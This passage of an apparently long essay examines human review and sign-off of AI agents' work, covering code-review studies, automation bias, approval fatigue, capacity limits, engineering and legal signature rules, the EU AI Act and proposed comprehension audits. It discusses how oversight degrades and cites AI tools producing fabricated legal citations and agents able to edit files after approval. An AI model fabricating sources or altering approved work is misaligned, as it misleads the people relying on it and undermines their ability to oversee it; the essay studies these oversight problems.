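| Most often approve after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Often pause a review because it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

When asked directly, 61.1% of respondents said they require more evidence before approving AI work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a second paper on the same survey, Rahman and colleagues add that respondents don't reject AI work on principle. They want a change to be limited in scope and explained, and to come from a person who has tested it and will answer questions. If the contributor hasn't done this work, the reviewer has to.

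All of this is self-reported. Asking people about human and AI work side by side invites them to describe a difference, and most people want to be seen as careful.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept a code revision, a small proposed change that a reviewer can approve with one click. The experiment varied how complex the code was and whether a label credited it to a person or an AI. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers accept more of the incorrect revisions.

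The result for complexity is more worrying. A cautious reviewer should approve less code when it is harder to follow. If people instead give difficult work the benefit of the doubt, they are more likely to approve an agent's mistakes when the work is complicated. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Larger pull requests aren't necessarily more complex, but the trend probably doesn't help.

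*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) also found that disclosing AI use didn't bias reviews, though the supposed author's seniority did. Every participant reviewed four pieces of code, two of which had a line in the commit message saying that AI had helped generate them. The supposed authors' names and ranks varied too.

Older and smaller studies are less consistent. Rahman and colleagues describe two such studies. In one, 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when the changes were labeled as machine-written. In the other, 28 students checked code harder and repaired it better when they knew an AI had written it.

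The survey and the experiments don't strictly contradict each other. A developer judging a snippet in an experiment has no project to protect and nobody to ask about ownership, and these are much of what the survey respondents say they care about. But the experiments are better evidence of the effect of a label by itself, which seems small. Many projects rely on labels. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of 118 popular software projects with AI policies, about half of which require contributors to disclose AI use. Disclosure may help with record-keeping, but on this evidence a principal shouldn't expect it to make reviewers catch more problems.

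### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of using one's own judgement. It is easiest to see when the machine is wrong and the person could have recognised the error.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had made some of these wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

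These figures can be read as a reviewer's rates of approving an AI's finished work. Inexperienced radiologists agreed with 80% of the correct suggestions and wrongly rated 80% of the images with incorrect ones. If all these errors came from agreeing with the suggestion, they approved good and bad suggestions equally often, so their approval was no evidence that a suggestion was right. Some may have chosen a third rating instead, which would make them slightly better reviewers. If the most experienced radiologists' errors also all came from agreeing with the suggestion, their agreement multiplied the odds that it was right by about 1.5, compared with 2.25 for the careful reviewer of market analyses.

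These people could rate mammograms, and they saw the whole image. They weren't careless or unqualified. According to Ghanem, a well-known review of the research by Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts as well as novices showed automation bias, and that training and instructions did little to prevent it. People were less prone to the bias when the machine's reliability varied, because they then kept checking it.

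### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue builds up over many decisions. Someone who has approved fifty good pieces in a row may look less closely at the fifty-first.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews that 400 people gave to AI agents' pull requests on public software projects over about seven months of 2025. In the earliest tenth of each person's reviews, reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests and wrote an average of 1.01 comments on specific lines. In the latest tenth, they approved 42.4% and wrote 0.79. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

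The reviewers became more lenient towards AI pull requests, but not towards everyone's. In January 2025 they approved AI pull requests less often than human ones from the same projects (30.7% against 37.8%). By June they approved AI pull requests about 10 percentage points more often. This is hard to reconcile with how the survey respondents described themselves, although the survey came later and asked different people.

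Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned that the agents were good would have approved more but inspected just as closely. This argument seems weak because better code gives reviewers fewer problems to comment on, so it would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers stayed just as careful. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of the code's quality, and that the agents received updates during 2025.

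A reviewer's own experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which is one good piece of evidence against a general improvement in the agents as the explanation. But people may also get better at using agents. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that people who appear as reviewers of an agent's pull request are often steering the agent. Someone on their hundredth pull request may write clearer instructions than on their first, and get better code back.

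Approval records can't settle this. Suppose the careful reviewer of market analyses starts rejecting only 30% of defective work instead of 60%.

| | Defective before review | Detection rate | Share approved | Defective share of approved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| Only the reviewer relaxes | 20% | 30% | 86% | 16% |
| The agent improves and the reviewer relaxes | 2% | 30% | 90% | 1.6% |

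The approval rate goes up in both later cases, but the owner of the bicycle-light company receives much worse work than before in one and much better work in the other. The last row also shows that relaxing isn't always a mistake. As Naito notes, people tend to miss rare defects more often than common ones. But an agent that produces few defects does less harm when its reviewer is tired than a bad agent does when its reviewer is alert.

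Bodkin and colleagues quote a harsher verdict from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), who argue that current ways of developing and deploying AI agents "do not support effective human oversight – they contribute to its degradation". The evidence from mammography supports this for people who see the machine's answer first. In software, reviewers comment less per line and approve more, which could reflect either degraded oversight or a well-judged response to better agents.

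### When volume exceeds capacity

Even a reviewer who never tires has only so many hours. Naito writes the constraint as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of pieces that need review in a given period, L is the time each one takes to review properly, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L is larger than C, some work goes unreviewed or reviewers spend less time on each piece. If that lasts, Naito argues, review becomes nominal. The institution goes on issuing approvals at its usual pace and looks from the outside as if it still works.

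The best evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time is a study of US patent examiners by Frakes and Wasserman (2017), which Naito cites. Examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The same examiners had more experience after promotion than before, so lack of time is a more natural explanation than lack of skill.

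Naito's main result is that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. Suppose the owner has twice the reviewer time she needs, and the load grows 30% a year. She runs out in 2.6 years if she adds no capacity, and in 3.9 years if she adds a tenth of her original capacity every year.

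Doubling her capacity at the start would add another 2.6 years, for 5.3 in total. Halving the growth rate to 15% would give a similar total of 5.0 years. Each further doubling of capacity adds the same 2.6 years and costs twice as much as the last, while halving the growth rate again extends the total to 9.6 years. Naito therefore recommends limiting how much work enters review, for instance by capping submissions per person, and treats hiring as a temporary measure.

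The arithmetic is sound, but growth of 30% a year can't continue forever, and Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. It is also meant for fields such as patents, courts and academic publishing, where anyone can submit work, mistakes have serious consequences and no mechanical check exists. A software company, by contrast, can decide how much to produce and can run tests.

Still, at He and colleagues' company, the drop in written comments was surprisingly close to the drop in reviewer time per pull request. The number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times its old level and the number of pull requests to 3.1 times, so if each review took as long as before, reviewers had time to cover about 48% of the share they used to. The share of pull requests with a written comment fell to 54% of its old level.

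The owner can have AI do the reviewing, and she doesn't have to repeat every review to know how good the AI reviewer is. She can estimate its detection rate by planting defects, which takes about the same effort whether it reviews a hundred pieces or a million. Naito objects that someone must verify the AI reviewer, which uses up human time again, but this overstates the problem.

Another reply is that better AI makes fewer errors, so each piece needs less attention. Naito has a stronger answer here. If AI triples the number of applications to a regulator, and better screening halves the regulator's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half. This may be acceptable to an owner, who also benefits from the extra work, but harmful approvals are less acceptable to the people they harm.

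### Spreading attention or concentrating it

A principal who can't review everything properly can either glance at everything or review some of it well. Suppose the owner has ten hours for 100 analyses, 20 of them defective. If she spends six minutes on each, she can review all 100 as the hurried reviewer does, and would catch 5% of the defective ones, or one analysis. If she spends half an hour on each, she can review 20 carefully. A random 20 would include about four defective ones, and she would catch 60% of those, or about 2.4.

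So careful review of a fifth of the work stops more than twice as many defects, and she also learns roughly how often the agent fails. She can do better by choosing the analyses where a mistake would do the most harm. The drawback is that 80 analyses go out unreviewed, and she has to be willing to say so.

Ghanem makes the same prediction about AI agents that work on computer security. He expects that, at high volume, people will catch more errors by limiting what an agent may do and auditing a sample of its actions than by approving every action. He offers this as a hypothesis and says it would be refuted if reviewers who approved every action still caught the same share of errors as the volume rose. Nobody seems to have run that test yet.

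### Conditions for effective review

Ghanem also lists conditions a human review must meet to add anything, each with an indicator of failure. Five of these conditions matter most for approving finished work.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The ability to do the task without AI | Share of planted defects caught without AI help |
| Time | More time than a competent reviewer would take | Median review time against the time available, and the length of the queue |
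| Information | The evidence, its origin and the AI's own doubts | Share of decisions made with any of these missing |
| Judgement before the verdict | A recorded view before seeing the machine's recommendation | Share of decisions with such a record, and how often the two disagree |
| Authority to stop | The power to halt the work before it does harm | Time from refusal to halt, measured in drills |

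Reviewer competence is the condition most likely to erode unnoticed. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Someone who learned the job that way may later have to review an agent doing it. Ghanem recommends regular scheduled practice without AI. But requiring reviewers to be able to do the task alone is too strict when the work is easier to check than to do. The share of planted defects they catch is a better test.

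Review time is the easiest sign of careful review to measure. If a competent person needs half an hour to read forty pages and the median review takes four minutes, the approvals are unreliable, and no test with planted errors is needed to show it. A long review time doesn't necessarily show that the review was careful. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median wait between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell. The wait most likely grew because the pull requests were sitting in a queue.

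The owner can check whether the reviewer had the sources and the log as well as the forty pages. It is also worth recording whether anyone opened them.

Recording a judgement first is the condition with the most direct support. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Someone reviewing finished work can still write down a rough expectation before opening it. An owner who guesses that a Polish competitor's light sells for 60 złoty will at least pause when the analysis puts it at 20. If the reviewer's first view never differs from the AI's, either the AI is excellent or the reviewer is recording that view after seeing the AI's work.

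Ghanem would also compare how often a reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. A reviewer who never overrules a machine with a measurable error rate isn't really reviewing. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person look at the work whenever one reviewer approves a long run of pull requests. With the earlier numbers, the careful reviewer would approve 20 analyses in a row about 1% of the time, and the hurried reviewer about 70% of the time. A long run could also mean that the agent has improved, so the second person should examine the work before blaming the reviewer.

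A reviewer's authority to stop work is the hardest to judge from records, because a reviewer who expects to be overruled will approve work instead of refusing it, leaving no overruled refusals to count. A principal can test this authority by planting a serious defect in work due the same afternoon. If the reviewer finds the defect and the work goes out anyway, better reviewing wouldn't have prevented it.

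## What a signature commits the signer to

A reviewer who has no real power to stop work may still have to sign it. When the owner of the bicycle-light company initials her agent's market analysis for the bank, she could mean that she examined it, that she understands it, or that she will answer for it if it is wrong. The bank can't tell from the initials which she means, and may well assume all three.

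Sign-off is a form of oversight only if the signer examines the work first, and how informative the approval is depends on that examination. Understanding the work makes the examination better. An owner who knows how the forecast works is more likely to notice that its growth rate is for bicycles instead of lights. But she could follow the whole argument without looking up a single figure. Her promise to answer for the analysis is evidence of its quality only if making the promise led her to check it.

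The promise can still be worth money. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 analyses are defective, a sound one gains the owner 1, and a defective one loses her 4. If a guarantor signs every analysis unread and repays her losses on the defective ones, she gains 0.80 per analysis before the guarantor's fee. That is twice what the careful reviewer was worth to her, although she uses as many bad analyses as she would with no review. But the guarantor pays out 80 for every hundred analyses and will charge at least 0.80 each, which leaves her with nothing.

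If the guarantor has the careful reviewer check the analyses first, only 8 defective ones get through. The payout falls to 32, so the fee can fall to 0.32. The owner gains 0.72 per analysis, pays 0.32 and keeps 0.40, before the cost of the reviewer's time. All of that gain comes from the review, and the guarantee contributes only by giving the guarantor a reason to arrange it.

### Engineers have to direct the work

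In the United States, a licensed engineer certifies plans by sealing them, under rules that each state sets. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023), a template from the national council of state licensing boards, allows engineers to seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The client must have brought the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm. The engineer must supervise the preparation of the documents and have input before they are complete, then review the final version and make any changes it needs. The engineer must document all of this.

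Suppose an engineer sends an AI agent two paragraphs about a footbridge and gets finished drawings back two hours later. The engineer can't seal the drawings, no matter how carefully they review them, because nobody supervised their preparation. The rule requires supervision as well as output review. That seems sensible if reviewers of finished bridge drawings miss as large a share of errors as the medical reviewers who found under a third of the planted ones.

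The template has an exception for taking over existing work, for instance when the original engineer is no longer available. The successor must perform all the professional services, including the calculations and the research into building codes, and must be able to prove it. Only tasks such as drafting don't need repeating. This rule is close to the dilemma that Relins and Birks described for police work, because an engineer who adopts a finished design must do most of the engineering again.

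Other engineering rules are looser. The code of the NSPE, the national society for licensed engineers, bars them from signing plans "not prepared under their direction and control". But the society's ethics board decided that an engineer who checks somebody else's plans "in some detail" may seal them, though NSPE adds that the engineer must also direct and control the work. The American Society of Civil Engineers cleared an engineer who had reviewed a set of plans, checked all the calculations and then sealed them (ASCE, 2005). Its code at the time prohibited sealing plans "not reviewed or prepared" under the engineer's supervisory control, and the word "reviewed" may explain the decision.

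States also differ on what a seal means. In Alabama, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's compilation, it can mean that the engineer reviewed another licensed professional's documents in enough depth to take responsibility for them. Utah's rule, reproduced by CounselStack, similarly accepts a thorough review and any necessary corrections. The North Carolina Administrative Code is stricter and requires the engineer to have the authority to reject the work both in progress and in final form.

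The Alabama and Utah provisions accept review in place of supervision only when another licensed professional prepared the work. The person sealing the plans then has evidence about the process as well as the plans themselves, because they know someone qualified made them. An AI agent has no licence, so an engineer who reviewed its footbridge design just as thoroughly probably couldn't rely on either provision.

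An engineer can also sign for only part of the work. In one case, an engineer designed an interface for a manufacturer's alarm system and sealed the manufacturer's drawings as well as his own. NSPE reports that its board thought he should have sealed only the interface, because he had no control over the rest. Similarly, the owner could tell the bank much more than her initials would by writing on the analysis that she checked the competitor prices and the forecast's arithmetic but not the market size.

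The NCEES template also requires that a digital signature become invalid if anyone changes the document. The same rule is useful for anyone who approves an agent's work, since an agent with access to the file can keep editing it after the approval.

### Lawyers can sign what others wrote

Federal courts in the United States let lawyers sign work they neither wrote nor supervised. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide how this rule applied to five lawyers who had signed two briefs in a patent dispute.

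One of the lawyers, who had practised for over thirty years, asked ChatGPT for helpful cases. At one point he told it to take the role of a judge and write the ruling he wanted, with case law to support it. He didn't check what it gave him. The briefs contained invented quotations and misdescribed several real cases. They also cited a case that didn't exist, under a number that belonged to a Social Security appeal. The judge had presided over that appeal and recognised the number.

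Two of the other signers never opened the briefs. A local lawyer read both in full but did not look up any citations because none seemed suspicious. The fifth, a junior lawyer, had made small corrections to his senior colleague's draft and had not been told to question its substance.

The court found that all five lawyers had broken the rule, even though four of them didn't know about ChatGPT and nobody meant to deceive anyone, because each signer has a duty to inquire and can't delegate it. The fines totaled $12,000 across four lawyers, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026). The junior lawyer received no further sanction because the judge thought his superiors had put him in an untenable position.

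Nobody had checked the citations, because each of the five lawyers who signed the briefs relied on somebody else to have done so. Their signatures could easily have been mistaken for five separate checks. The local lawyer's mistake is the most instructive, since he did read the briefs. A fabricated case looks like a real one on the page, so he would have had to look it up to find out. The judge pointed out that the lawyers who hadn't read the briefs could simply have stayed out of trouble by not signing. The remaining signatures would then have been a better guide to how many people had read the briefs.

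This also hurt the client. The court struck one of the briefs and allowed a replacement only with the bad citations removed, so the client couldn't substitute better ones.

Later that month, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and because she gave evasive answers when the court asked what had happened. The same appeals court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided against it because lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate filings. The certificate would have given the court little extra assurance, since a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it could do the same with a certificate.

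### European rules on review and understanding

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI wrote or altered a text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law therefore treats examining a text and taking responsibility for it as separate conditions, which different parties can meet. For example, a company can hold editorial responsibility for an article that an employee reviewed.

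Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define that review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Spelling checks, reviews by another AI system and "cursory editorial approval" don't count. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption from labelling no longer applies, much as the engineer's digital signature becomes invalid when the file changes.

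This rule doesn't cover the owner's market analysis, because she sends it to her bank instead of publishing it. It generally doesn't cover her product listings either, because the Commission excludes product descriptions, but that exclusion doesn't extend to claims about matters such as consumer safety. A listing that calls a light safe for night riding might therefore need a label or a proper review.

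A publisher that leaves off the label in effect claims that somebody reviewed the text. If the claim is false, a large company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But readers can't tell whether the review took place, and the publisher doesn't have to show that its reviewers catch any particular share of errors.

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, requires that overseers be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation. INNOQ's *Article 14* summarizes the further requirement that they be able to intervene and override it. The understanding required is of the system rather than of the particular output being approved. A bank employee could know all the weaknesses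 of a credit-scoring system and still approve its refusals without reading them. Article 14 makes such an employee capable of oversight, but that helps only if they look at the refusals.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They will apply from August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

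### Approving a work doesn't make someone its author

US copyright law does not make someone the author of a work for commissioning it, approving it and agreeing to answer for it. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright protects an AI's output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". A person can do this by creatively arranging or modifying the output, but not merely by writing prompts. In the report itself, the Office compared prompting to commissioning an artist and rejected the argument that people become authors by adopting an output they like.

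In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose applicant had named a machine as its only author. The court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute, so it didn't rule on the Office's view on whether prompting makes someone an author.

Even if commissioning and approving a work gives a person too little control to be its author, it can give them enough to oversee it, because the two roles require different kinds of control. Copyright depends on who determined the words or the picture. To oversee the work, a person needs enough control that they would have stopped it if it had been bad. An editor who hasn't written any of a magazine's articles but rejects nine out of ten submissions has a great deal of control over what readers see.

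If the owner rearranges the agent's forty pages and rewrites the summary in her own words, she could have copyright in those contributions without having checked any of the figures. She might instead sign the original version unchanged and be answerable to the bank for an analysis that her competitors are largely free to copy.

The NCEES conditions are closer to a test of authorship than the lawyers' rule is, because the engineer must have input before the work is complete. Anyone who borrows a rule from one profession for AI work should probably first decide which kind of control they want. A rule that requires creative input may lead people to make changes just to satisfy it, without making the text more likely to be true.

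### Does signing only move the blame?

Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An employee who has to sign a hundred AI-written reports a day is in this position, because signing doesn't improve the reports but gives the company someone to blame when one causes harm.

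Green (2022) examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and argued from the available evidence that people generally can't do what those policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore give officials and the public false confidence in a faulty system. He recommended that agencies show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both claims to public review.

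The court cases give this objection some support. Lawyers were responsible for what they signed long before ChatGPT, and some still file fabricated citations. Elrod cites a database that had counted 239 such cases involving US lawyers by February 2026, and thinks the problem is getting worse. The count doesn't include lawyers who caught and removed a fabrication because they were about to sign, so it can't settle whether the duty works.

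The size of the fines is another reason for doubt. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes three hours that a lawyer could bill at $400 each, 30% of unchecked AI drafts contain a fabrication, and somebody notices half of those. Skipping the check saves $1,200 and carries a 15% chance of being caught, so it pays unless being caught costs more than $8,000. A $2,500 fine is far below that, so most of the deterrent must come from embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of professional discipline.

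Courts can at least stop blame from falling on whoever has the least power. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania sanctioned a supervising lawyer over false citations in a document prepared by a new lawyer, whom the supervisor had fired. The supervisor hadn't read the cases. The court also sanctioned a local lawyer who had signed at the supervisor's request, and it remarked that the supervisor hadn't explained why she treated the mistake as a reason to fire someone instead of as a lesson.

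The main reply to the objection is that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a simulated flying task made fewer automation bias errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

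In a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), however, making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The pilots seem the closer comparison for most sign-off because, like lawyers and engineers, they already had professional duties. Adding a signature may not make such people feel more responsible.

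Accountability also doesn't give signers more time to review. At the software company whose reviewers couldn't keep up with its doubled output, personal liability might have led some of them to refuse work, which would have helped if the company had accepted the refusals. Otherwise, they would have become crumple zones, taking the blame for errors they didn't have time to catch.

### Comprehension audits

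Of the three claims a signer might make, the claim to understand the work is the hardest for an outsider to verify. Understanding may also be declining the fastest of the three at AI companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether anyone still understands such research.

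Independent auditors with long-term access to a company would choose a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for the whole contribution, even if AI agents did nearly all of it. The company would propose who attends, but the auditors could insist on others and disregard anyone who had no part in the work.

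The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. The contributors get too little notice to learn the material from scratch. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. They must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after making the contribution, because the auditors want to know what the contributors understood when they approved it.

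No single person has to understand everything, but for each important aspect at least one of them must. The required depth varies.

| Depth required | Aspects of the contribution |
|---|---|
| Thorough understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process followed |
| Good familiarity | Key findings, analysis of the results |
| No more than the industry generally has | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour |

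If the auditors find even one critical gap in the contributors' understanding, the contribution fails, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the contributors show that they understand it. An executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline. After repeated failures, or a failure that affects a critical system, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. A smaller gap in a less important area leads to a conditional pass with its own deadline. If the team doesn't meet the auditors in time, its contribution goes on hold as though it had failed. Any pause stays in force during an appeal.

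When someone who understood an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the people still building on it about two months to learn how it works.

The audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding, so they need to cover only a sample of the work. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. In that case, Bodkin and colleagues would rely more on warning signs, such as little human review, to choose which contributions to examine.

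A failed audit has consequences for the company's releases, not for individuals' careers. Bodkin and colleagues prohibit discipline and poor performance reviews over a failure, partly to avoid creating scapegoats. They also expect the audits to make people more careful. These aims could conflict, but having to explain one's work to a knowledgeable stranger holds people accountable even without punishment, and a paused release is unpleasant enough to encourage care.

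A comprehension audit tests people's understanding of the work, not the work itself. A team could explain every detail of an experiment and still share a mistaken reason for trusting it. To find out whether her reviewer examines analyses properly, an owner would do better to plant defects in them. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried comprehension audits in practice and that the grading needs refinement.

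### Can approval without comprehension mean anything?

Approving a machine-checked proof can be meaningful even if nobody fully understands it, contrary to Bodkin and colleagues' claim that approval without comprehension is meaningless. When the Lean community certified the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could explain the whole argument, yet a false proof would almost certainly not have passed. If auditors had required the contributors to explain the argument as the design of their contribution, the contributors would have failed, and anyone who wanted to use the theorem would have had to wait.

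The people who certified the proof thoroughly understood what the formal statement meant and what it takes for a kernel to accept a proof, and their verdict depended on nothing else. So a signer needs to understand whatever the verdict depends on, which may be much less than the whole work. An owner who approves 5,000 product listings after an automatic search for safety claims needs to know, among other things, which words the search looks for.

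In AI research, the verdict usually depends on how people designed an experiment and what they think its results imply, which no kernel can check. Comprehension audits cover these aspects, and the claim is much more plausible there. Bodkin and colleagues themselves allow exceptions, since they reject AI review as a substitute for human understanding only "in the absence of a proof of adequacy".

A signer can understand too little even when the work comes with a proof. The Lean code for some OpenAI papers left out the main theorem. A reader could have noticed the gap without following any of the proofs, but only by comparing the theorem in the code with the one in the paper.
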